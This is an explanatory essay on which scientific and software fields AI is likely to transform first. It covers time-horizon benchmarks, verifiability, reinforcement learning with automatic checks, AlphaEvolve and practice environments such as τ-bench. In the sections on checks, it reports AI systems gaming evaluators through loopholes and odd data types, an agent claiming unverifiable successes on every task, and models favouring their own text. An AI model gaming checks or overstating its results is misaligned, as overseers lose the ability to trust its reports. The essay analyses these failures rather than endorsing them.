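# Which Scientific and Software Fields AI Is Likely to Change First

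## What it means for a field to change first

Many forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change some kinds of work years before others. They usually expect the first to be mathematics, software engineering, sciences with large stores of data, and office work that consists mostly of handling records. Comparing how people fix a software bug with how they develop a new drug helps show why there might be an order.

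To fix a bug, a programmer reads a description of the problem, finds and rewrites the faulty lines, and runs the program's tests, which are small automatic checks on its behaviour. If the tests pass, customers may have the repaired program the same day. In 2023 the best AI systems could already fix simple bugs without help, the kind that take a person a few minutes. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that the best current systems can do software tasks that take a person eight hours or more, such as building a complete code library from scratch.

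A chemist with a promising molecule is much further from finishing. AI can help choose the molecule, but patients still have to take the drug and doctors have to wait to see what happens. The last phase of human trials alone takes one to four years, according to the official US figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and a regulator's decision comes after that. If AI changes the programmer's work years before the chemist's, the reason could lie in the AI, the work itself, or the institutions around it.

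### Tasks, models and time horizons

A *task* is one piece of work with a result, such as fixing a bug. A *job* is the set of tasks one person does. A programmer who fixes bugs also reviews colleagues' code, talks to customers and argues about what to build next. A *field* is the jobs and institutions that produce one kind of output. An AI system can take over a task without taking over the job, and it can change many jobs while the field still produces about as much as before.

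Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long tasks are, so the definition of a single task matters. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does not count work that splits easily into independent pieces as one long task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could work on them at the same time. Debugging a complicated system is a long task because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

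A *model* is the program at the core of an AI system. Developers build a network with a very large number of adjustable connections, rather than writing out the model's behaviour by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights, in response to the network's mistakes on examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model general-purpose if it can do many kinds of task. It also notes that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after this initial training. An important one is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

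An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a browser, to work on a task step by step until it is finished. To fix a bug, an agent opens the files, changes a line and runs the tests. If they fail, it reads the error message and tries again. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

Most benchmarks give a percentage, which is hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. METR's *time horizon* is an attempt to do better. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half. Writing $t$ for the time a person needs and $h$ for the horizon,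 the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ this is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which it equals 0.8, which works out at $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$ and is therefore always shorter.

This number measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire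 or a freelancer, who may need two hours for something that a person familiar with the project would do much faster.

Equal multiples in time horizon do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

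### Four senses of change

People who say that AI has changed a field may mean any of four things, and many disagreements about which field changes first arise because people are using different meanings.

The claim may be about *capability*, meaning what parts of the field's work AI can do. Time horizons and other benchmarks are evidence only for this kind of claim. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. Even as a measure of capability, the chart is limited because its tasks are tidier than most paid work, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own staff's work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and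 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected, since METR itself warns that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. But a factor of 33 is large enough that anyone who says AI can do a task should also say in what setting it did so.

The claim may instead be about use, meaning how many people in the field use AI and for how much of their work. Use can grow much faster than any other effect. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

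A field can also change in its *output*, meaning that it produces more or better results than before. In software, those results might be working features, and in medicine, treatments that help patients. Counting intermediate products, such as lines of code or candidate molecules, is not enough to show that output has improved.

The last sense is a change in *jobs and institutions*: whom employers hire, what juniors learn, who has to sign off on a result, and how people get credit for it. These changes are usually the slowest to show up in statistics. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, though demand for early-career workers had weakened in some occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as writing.

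Drug development ranks fairly early if fields are ordered by what AI can do, but late if they are ordered by what reaches patients. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received its AI-designed drug in a Phase III trial, the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Although the announcement is the company's own, it is enough to show that AI can help produce a molecule good enough to test on patients at that scale. As of October 2026, however, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the nearest candidate, zasocitinib, was waiting for a decision due in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

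### Why leave general autonomy out

*General autonomy* here means an AI system's ability to do most kinds of human work, including unfamiliar work, over long periods without human direction. It is close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence, which The Star describes as machines that can do most of what a skilled human can. General autonomy puts more emphasis on handling unfamiliar work and working without supervision.

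A system with general autonomy could enter almost any field that runs on computers and work out for itself how to be useful there. Some fields might still change before others, since laws and laboratories would not speed up to match, but the order would depend much less on the differences between kinds of desk work. The period before that is more interesting, when systems are very strong at some things and weak at others.

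People have such systems now. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article describes the newest models as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the weakness is shrinking.

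General autonomy also requires learning on the job, and the best-known test of this uses a board game. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch counted 21 objectives in the opening segment, which takes a person two to four hours to play. It picked the game because it is obscure, so models were unlikely to know it from training, and because it needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision could not explain a poor score.

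The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes. Their weights did not change between games, so anything they learned could carry over only through those notes or the running summaries that replace a model's record of its work when the record grows too long.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 or so objectives that an expert completes (the expert baseline was a single experienced player at that stage). Fatigue in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round, compared with 3.5 for random play. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which gave them about half as many rounds a day as the expert. The models also tried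 few of the possible decks, although they could use most of their games to experiment. A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more explicit guide that Epoch wrote later helped more.

That result is already out of date. Epoch now measures learning as a model's best score at the end of a ten-game run minus its best score when it gets only two games and no practice. In July the difference was zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting and other leading models two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have averaged above the median of the human players Epoch recruited over the summer. A high score can come from starting well rather than from learning, though, and Astra's first results relied so heavily on one overpowered card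 that Epoch banned the card. The test's set-up may also have caused some of the July failure. An outside auditor thought the models were capable of learning more than they did in the test, and Epoch found that changing when a model's record is summarised could move some scores by one to three objectives.

Models learn a modest amount from experience, so the claim that they cannot, which was a fair reading in July, is now too strong. Much of what they can do still comes from training before they are put to work. Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training would raise scores on this game, and that AI companies had not made it a priority. If that is right, it matters a lot which kinds of work companies can train models on, and how cheaply. This would matter much less if models could learn any trade by practising it.

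### The argument in four premises

The case for an early group of fields goes as follows.

1. AI improves fastest where checking a result is cheap.
2. AI improves sooner where people already do the work, and record it, on computers.
3. A field changes when AI speeds up the steps that limit it and people accept the results.
4. Mathematics, software, data-rich science and record-based office work meet these conditions better than most fields do.

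Therefore these fields change first, and they do so without general autonomy.

A "cheap" check here is inexpensive, fast and accurate, and the *verifiability* of a kind of work is how well its checks meet all three criteria. Verifiability matters mainly because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A field's *bottlenecks* are the steps that limit it. For example, if a drug spends years in trials, choosing the molecule in a week instead of a year gets the drug to patients less than a year sooner. Acceptance means that whoever decides, such as a customer, a journal's referee or a regulator, is willing to rely on the result. Data-rich science includes subjects such as weather forecasting, where models can learn from decades of recorded measurements. Record-based office work means handling invoices, insurance claims, accounts and similar records.

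The conditions about checking and records concern AI's capability. On their own, they give no reason to expect more output or different jobs. The step from capability to a changed field depends entirely on the premise about bottlenecks and acceptance. Someone could accept that AI will soon be superb at mathematics and still doubt that mathematics as a field will change early. Someone could also accept every general premise but deny that office work meets the conditions.

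The four premises also don't specify how to weigh the conditions against each other, so a field with excellent checks and poor records might change before or after one with poor checks and excellent records. Because "first" is a comparison, examples of change in the fields expected to lead cannot establish by themselves that those fields changed first. Evidence that a field with slow, expensive checks and few digital records, such as nursing, had changed as early and as much would count against the conclusion.

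## Outputs that can be checked cheaply

The best-known version of the premise that AI improves fastest where checking a result is cheap comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). His law makes two claims: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives no unit for verifiability, so "proportional" is best taken loosely. He does break it down into five properties:

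- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Fast*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scalable*: many checks can run at the same time.
- *Low noise*: the result of the check closely tracks how good the solution is.
- *Continuous reward*: the check can rank solutions, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei's examples include a sudoku, a website like Instagram, an essay and a new diet. Here is how well each one meets the five properties.

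| | Sudoku | Website | Essay | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes for whether a button works, less so for design | For facts, but not for argument or style | Mostly, if the aim is something like fewer heart attacks |
| Fast | Yes | Yes, for visible faults | No, fact-checking can take longer than writing | No, it takes years |
| Scalable | Yes | Yes, once someone has written automatic tests | Only with many readers | Only with thousands of volunteers |
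| Low noise | Yes | Fairly, though tests miss some faults | No, readers disagree | No, people stray from diets and differ in other ways |
| Continuous reward | Not really, since a nearly full grid can be far from right | Yes, the share of tests that pass | Roughly, since readers can rank essays | Yes, researchers can compare rates of disease |

A diet trial gives a finely graded result, unlike a sudoku, but it is useless for training AI because each result takes years. In most AI benchmarks, as in a sudoku, an answer is either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging over many problems to get a graded score. He also writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website works, which is true of faults a visitor can see but not of hidden ones, such as leaking passwords.

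The "asymmetry" in Wei's title is the gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking it. For training, how much effort checking takes matters more than the size of this gap. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A computer does both in an instant, though, so the sum would still make a good training task.

People can also make work easier to check. Marking a competition problem from scratch takes skill, but anyone can mark it with an answer key. A programmer who writes good tests once can use them to check any number of attempts at the same program. How easily a field's work can be checked therefore depends partly on how much effort people have already put into building checks.

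AI can clearly learn tasks that are easy to check, but its record on benchmarks doesn't show whether it learns them faster than other tasks. Wei supports his law by observing that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, because a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. That leaves almost no hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

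### How a check trains a model

The way developers now train models is a better reason to believe the law. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, an automatic check supplies the score instead of a person's opinion. Suppose a developer has a maths problem and its answer. The model writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A short program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

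Say 4 attempts pass. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A common method, group relative policy optimization, then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Each of the four passing attempts gets a score of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each of the twelve failing attempts gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the words in the passing attempts more probable and the words in the failing attempts less probable, by an amount that depends on the size of the score. Training then continues with another problem.

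A success counts for more when it is rare. If only one attempt in 16 had passed, it would have scored +3.87 and each failure −0.26. But if all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Useful training problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time. Pareto.AI, a training-data vendor, reports in the blog post *90% of human expertise is not verifiable* that AI labs often ask for tasks on which a model succeeds in 1 to 7 of 10 attempts. In one of its data science projects, roughly 70% of tasks needed adjustment to fit the labs' range.

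This kind of training needs many checks, partly because the score is so crude. Training reinforces every word in a passing attempt equally, including mistakes that happened not to matter, so the useful steps stand out only over many attempts. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small experiment with a related method that samples one answer per question. Even so, each of the main training runs scored about 61,000 answers in around three hours. A person spending five minutes on each answer would need about two and a half years of full-time work to score them.

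### How a check finds answers

Checks are also useful after a model is trained. Suppose it has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that 200 independent attempts all fail is $0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$, so at least one is right about 98% of the time. On average, four are right and 196 are wrong. Someone who picks an answer at random still has only a 2% chance of being right, so nearly all the benefit of the extra attempts depends on having a check.

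The check also has to be accurate. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, it accepts about ten of them along with the four right ones, so most of the accepted answers are wrong.

The 98% figure holds only if the model has the same chance of success on every problem. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts on one problem in five, and never on the others, also averages 2%, but two hundred attempts at each problem will solve only that one in five. Real tasks seem to divide somewhat like this, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

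AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, improves on plain repetition by building each round of guesses on the best earlier ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the method with the puzzle of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without creating any triangles or loops of four. A person describes the problem, writes a simple starting program and supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result. Here the score could be the number of links, with a penalty for each forbidden loop. A language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes variations on them. The evaluator scores the variations, and the best ones join the pool that the model draws on next. The pool improves while the model's weights stay fixed. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption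 on TPUs* (2026) adds that the selection balances high scores against diversity.

Asking a language model for a new program is slower and more expensive than scoring a network of links, so Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for good networks within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One call to the model could then lead to millions of quick checks. The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, and beating the published bound on one of the simpler problems cost as little as a few dollars in model fees.

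Their experience supports Wei's decision to include continuous reward. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs, because it rose whenever an arrangement got closer to a solution.

Fast checks seem less essential than Wei suggests. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from its language model and an evaluator that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and its evaluations can run for hours on many processors. A system that makes better guesses needs fewer checks, so each check can take longer. AlphaEvolve has also found uses outside mathematics, including data-centre scheduling and simplifying computer circuits, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

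A good check wasn't enough by itself. On a problem about Nikodym sets, sets of points that satisfy a condition about lines, AlphaEvolve at first got stuck on constructions that were clearly worse than known ones. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a better size was possible, without saying how to reach it, and it found constructions of that size. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

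### Different ways to be hard to check

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as areas that often lack cheap, clear and low-noise evaluators. The reasons vary among these areas and affect how soon AI is likely to make progress in each.

For some checks, the only obstacle is cost. Human judges can mark a long mathematical proof to an agreed standard, but their time is expensive. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends more tests like this, which use a profession's existing way of judging work. A developer with a larger budget can buy more of these checks. It can also train a cheap model to predict the judges' marks and use the judges only for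 spot checks.

Money helps less when a check is slow. A company with enough money can test a thousand diets at once, but it still has to wait years for the results before it can use them to design better diets. Businesses are also slow to test. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI model in charge of hiring, ordering and permits. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. That result is informative, but it took two months to get a single score. Simulators and early indicators can speed up checking if they predict the slow result well.

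Running more checks costs more but reduces some of the noise. Averaging 100 independent checks cuts random error to a tenth, but it doesn't reduce errors that all the checks share, such as a preference for confident writing.

Readers of the essay in Wei's list may agree on its facts but still disagree about what makes an essay good. Hiring more readers gives a more precise average of their opinions, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Developers may therefore overcome the expense of checking sooner than disagreement over standards, because they can pay for a check only once someone has decided what it should measure. This argument is about incentives, and there is little evidence for it. Chatbots are an obvious exception, because developers have trained them on people's preferences for years. The developers chose a standard, roughly what the average rater likes, and the models got better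 by that standard, though a reader with unusual taste may not see much improvement.

### Checks that are hard to fool

A check that takes little effort can still be a bad one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks checks in eight tiers by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

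| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A formal verifier, such as a proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that run automatically, or rewards for individual steps | Coding agents |
| III | A physical experiment or a simulator | Robotic laboratories |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | A stand-in measure that may not match the real goal | Research loops that rerun experiments mechanically |
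| VI | A human expert's judgement | People and AI working together |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or system logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | Models that grade models |

This ranking does not consider how much time or money a check takes. A chemistry experiment is on Tier III, although it may take days. A model that grades another model's work is on Tier VIII, the bottom tier, although it has three of Wei's five properties: it takes seconds, can grade thousands of answers at once and produces a continuous score. Theorem proving and coding are unusual because their checks take little time or money and are fairly hard to fool.

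Some of the placings are debatable. An expert may be the only one to notice that a real source doesn't support the sentence that cites it, yet Ding and colleagues rank experts below comparison with sources because a system can mislead an expert. The case for putting model judgement last is stronger. Research reviewed in the survey found that a strong model agrees with human preferences about 80% of the time, but that models give higher marks to text they recognise as their own. In one audit, a research agent that worked from prompts alone reported success on all eight of its tasks, and the auditor couldn't verify any of those successes. Most of the research agents in the survey rely heavily on Tiers IV to VIII.

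A check that works well can also become unreliable when a system optimises against it. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in its evaluators. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, the search can settle on functions that are positive at those points and negative between them. AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring code, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the code mishandled.

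The same thing can happen in training. Suppose that, in the earlier group of 16 attempts, 4 are right and another 4 pass through a loophole. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, and all eight passing attempts score +1, so training reinforces the loophole as much as the correct method. If the loophole is easier, it will probably spread. Wei's "low noise" property therefore can't be fully established before training starts, because a check that was accurate on ordinary attempts may not be accurate on attempts that training has shaped to pass it. This also matters outside mathematics, since code can pass its tests and still be unusable.

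Even when an output passes a check without exploiting a flaw in it, the result may establish less than people want to know. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve looked for a function with certain properties on singularities, which are points where a geometric shape isn't smooth. The evaluator tested a finite list of singularities, so a perfect score showed only that the function had those properties on that list. Georgiev and colleagues had the same problem with the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set that contains a line in every direction. Their evaluator measured AlphaEvolve's constructions for many prime numbers, but only a proof could cover infinitely many. For three dimensions, other AI tools wrote a proof and converted it into a form that a proof assistant could check. The proof for four dimensions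 was too hard for the conversion tool, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

### Whether skill spreads to work without checks

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects rapid progress on verifiable tasks, but he mostly doesn't expect training on them to make models equally good at everything else. He thinks other skills have to come from generalisation, "fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitation. If training on checkable tasks did improve all skills equally, checkability would have little effect on which fields change first.

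Yin and colleagues tested how far skills generalise in both directions, varying the questions a model practised on separately from the way it was scored. Earlier comparisons had changed both at once, so nobody could tell which made the difference. The team trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with 4 billion weights, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training method. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The score came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with the known one, or from a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human preferences that rates the whole response without being given the right answer.

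The results below are percentages. MATH500 and AIME both test mathematics, but AIME is much harder. HumanEval tests coding. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test how well a model handles open-ended requests by having another AI model choose between two responses.

| Prompts and score | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
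| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Skill transferred more fully from chat to maths than from maths to chat. Training on chat gave the model 93% of the MATH500 gain that it got from training on maths with a verifier. Training on maths with a verifier produced 71% of the chat-trained model's gain on Arena-Hard and only 45% on AlpacaEval 2. More checkable data didn't seem to close the gap, since another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

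Karpathy's view implies that the verifier should have a large advantage at mathematics, but it barely had one. It did help on AIME, the hardest test, but not when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model twice the size. The larger model scored 15.7 on AIME after chat training and 13.5 after training on maths with a verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. A reward model is also fast, scalable and continuous, so it has several of Wei's properties. Perhaps those properties matter more than a strict standard of truth, at least in a short training run, when a model has little time to find the reward model's weaknesses.

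These results may not carry over directly to the leading systems, because the models tested were small and wrote fairly short answers without extended reasoning or tools. Most of the maths gain appeared after only 1,000 chat prompts, which suggests that training brought out abilities the model already had. Building new abilities may depend more on a strict check. The chat-trained model also had an advantage on the open-ended tests, since an AI judge and a reward model probably give high scores to similar answers. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different judge, all the scores fell sharply and the gaps narrowed, although the chat-trained model stayed ahead.

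Views differ on whether AI capabilities improve together. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that progress was unlikely to stall because "every capability we can measure" had so far followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, considers it a common mistake in AI forecasting to assume that capabilities arrive together. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview he gave in July, he argues that mathematics and coding pulled ahead because models could attempt a problem, check the answer and reinforce what worked. He says almost everything else lacks such a check. For example, an AI learning to run a café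 this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

Anthropic's evidence doesn't answer Ord's argument. A Claude model judged whether the open-ended tasks had succeeded, the verdict on code quality came from staff impressions, and both concern software, where feedback is unusually good. The phrase "we can measure" also leaves out the kinds of work where a lag would be hardest to see. But Ord's contrast is too sharp. Reward models are a check of sorts, and AI has improved at hard-to-check work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. Scoring that gave credit for partial progress revealed a steady trend in what had looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest attempts were so bad that there would have been nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable at the time.

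Nobody has good evidence on whether the gap is growing. Wiblin points out that no existing test can compare rates of improvement on tidy and messy work, and that it isn't clear what being 20% better at one and 10% better at the other would mean. He also reports that METR and many others regard the density of feedback as the best single predictor of where AI advances fastest. Most of the support for that comes from coding, which AI companies have worked on harder than any other skill. They chose it partly for its good feedback, but also because programmers are expensive and better coding speeds up the companies' own research, so some of coding's lead may be due to the money and attention it has received.

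## Digital records and practice environments

Programmers have given AI developers good checks and extensive computer records of their work, including the description of each fault, the change that fixed it and the test results. The second premise of the argument is that AI improves sooner in fields where people already work on computers and keep records of their work there.

*Structured data* here means inputs, actions and outcomes recorded in a consistent form that a program can read. For a refund, the input is the customer's order and request, the action is the clerk's decision, and the outcome is where the money and goods ended up. A lot of digital data lacks at least one of these. According to *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, much of what people call big data consists of transaction records, which firms mostly produce as a by-product of doing business. A sales record includes the price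 a buyer paid, but not what the salesperson did to get that price.

Language models learn a great deal from ordinary, unstructured writing, but structured data is more useful for learning a particular job because it links what a worker did to the result.

Good records and cheap checks often go together, but a kind of work can have either without the other.

| | Rich records | Few records |
|---|---|---|
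| **Easy to check** | Fixing a software bug: the project's history holds the old code, the change and the test results | Fixing a leaking pipe: turning on the water shows whether the repair worked, but few plumbers write down each step |
| **Hard to check** | Choosing whom to hire: companies keep CVs, interview scores and appraisals, but never learn how the people they rejected would have done | Settling a quarrel between colleagues: nobody notes what they said, and they may disagree about whether it helped |

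Developers can use records to train a model by imitation, so that it learns to produce the action a skilled person took when given the same input. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use practice environments for a newsletter published by Epoch AI. One interviewee explained that imitation needs only one good example of a task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. Imitation is therefore more practical where good examples are easy to get but reliable checks are not. Rich records can partly make up for poor checks, although a model that imitates a company's past hiring decisions will also pick up the company's bad habits.

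Data can also matter when results are equally easy to check. GPT-4 played much better chess than GPT-3.5, although chess results were equally easy to check for both models. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach treats the improvement as evidence that a model's abilities depend on what AI companies choose to put into training. This is weak evidence by itself because GPT-4 was also stronger in most other ways.

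### What makes a setting good for practice

In the 1980s, Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues, the best way to predict which jobs computers would change was to ask whether a programmer could write out the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. The question to ask now is how well a model can practise the work. He gives three conditions for the setting in which it practises:

- *Resettable*: the model can start a new attempt.
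- *Efficient*: it can make many attempts.
- *Rewardable*: an automatic process can score each attempt.

The last of these is the easy check discussed earlier. The first two concern the setting, and they usually require that the model can see the relevant facts and that a program can operate the tools. An agent managing a stockroom can't learn much if its database lists three bottles and the shelf is empty. It also can't make thousands of quick attempts if somebody has to walk to the shelf for each one.

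A *practice environment* is a software copy of a work setting that meets these conditions. Barber and Denain describe it as a set of actions the model can take, plus the surroundings that determine their effects. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. For a bug-fixing task, the environment is a copy of the code from just before somebody fixed the bug, and the grader runs the tests. For spreadsheet work, the environment is an imitation of Excel, and the grader might compare the model's table of revenue by region with a correct one. One imitation spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks. If a program has no interface for other programs, the model can work from screenshots and click buttons as a person would.

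Practicing on copies of real systems avoids two problems. On a real system, an agent can't undo a purchase, and the owner may not want it there. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging program Slack. A model's attempts at a task cost much less. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives the example of a model that makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $480 in total, or $7.50 each. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to buy expensive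 ones. But even if its estimate were ten times too low, the attempts would still be cheap compared with those in a real business, such as the café in Stockholm.

### Turning refunds into practice

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop that handles returns, exchanges and cancelled orders. It was built to test agents, but a developer could also train them in this kind of environment. Building one takes five steps.

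1. *Copy the records.* The shop has a database of 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
2. *Build the tools.* The agent has 15 functions, of which seven change the database. To return goods, for example, it supplies an order number, the items and a payment method.
3. *Write down the rules.* A document tells the agent what the shop allows. A customer can exchange an order only after delivery, and can return or exchange items from each order only once.
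4. *Simulate the customer.* A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.
5. *Score the result.* A program compares the final database with the correct one and looks for any facts that the customer needed to hear.

In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The rules don't let her do both. Her hidden instructions are to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much she would save each way. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its replies include both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The rest of its wording doesn't affect the result. A program restores the original database before each new attempt.

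The simulated shop differs from a real one in several ways, some of which result from making the task easy to score. Yao and colleagues kept rewriting each customer's instructions until only one outcome was correct, whereas real customers change their minds or want things the rules don't mention. Under the shop's policy, an agent should get the customer's confirmation before making a return, but it can earn full marks without asking, so training on this score would not reward asking.

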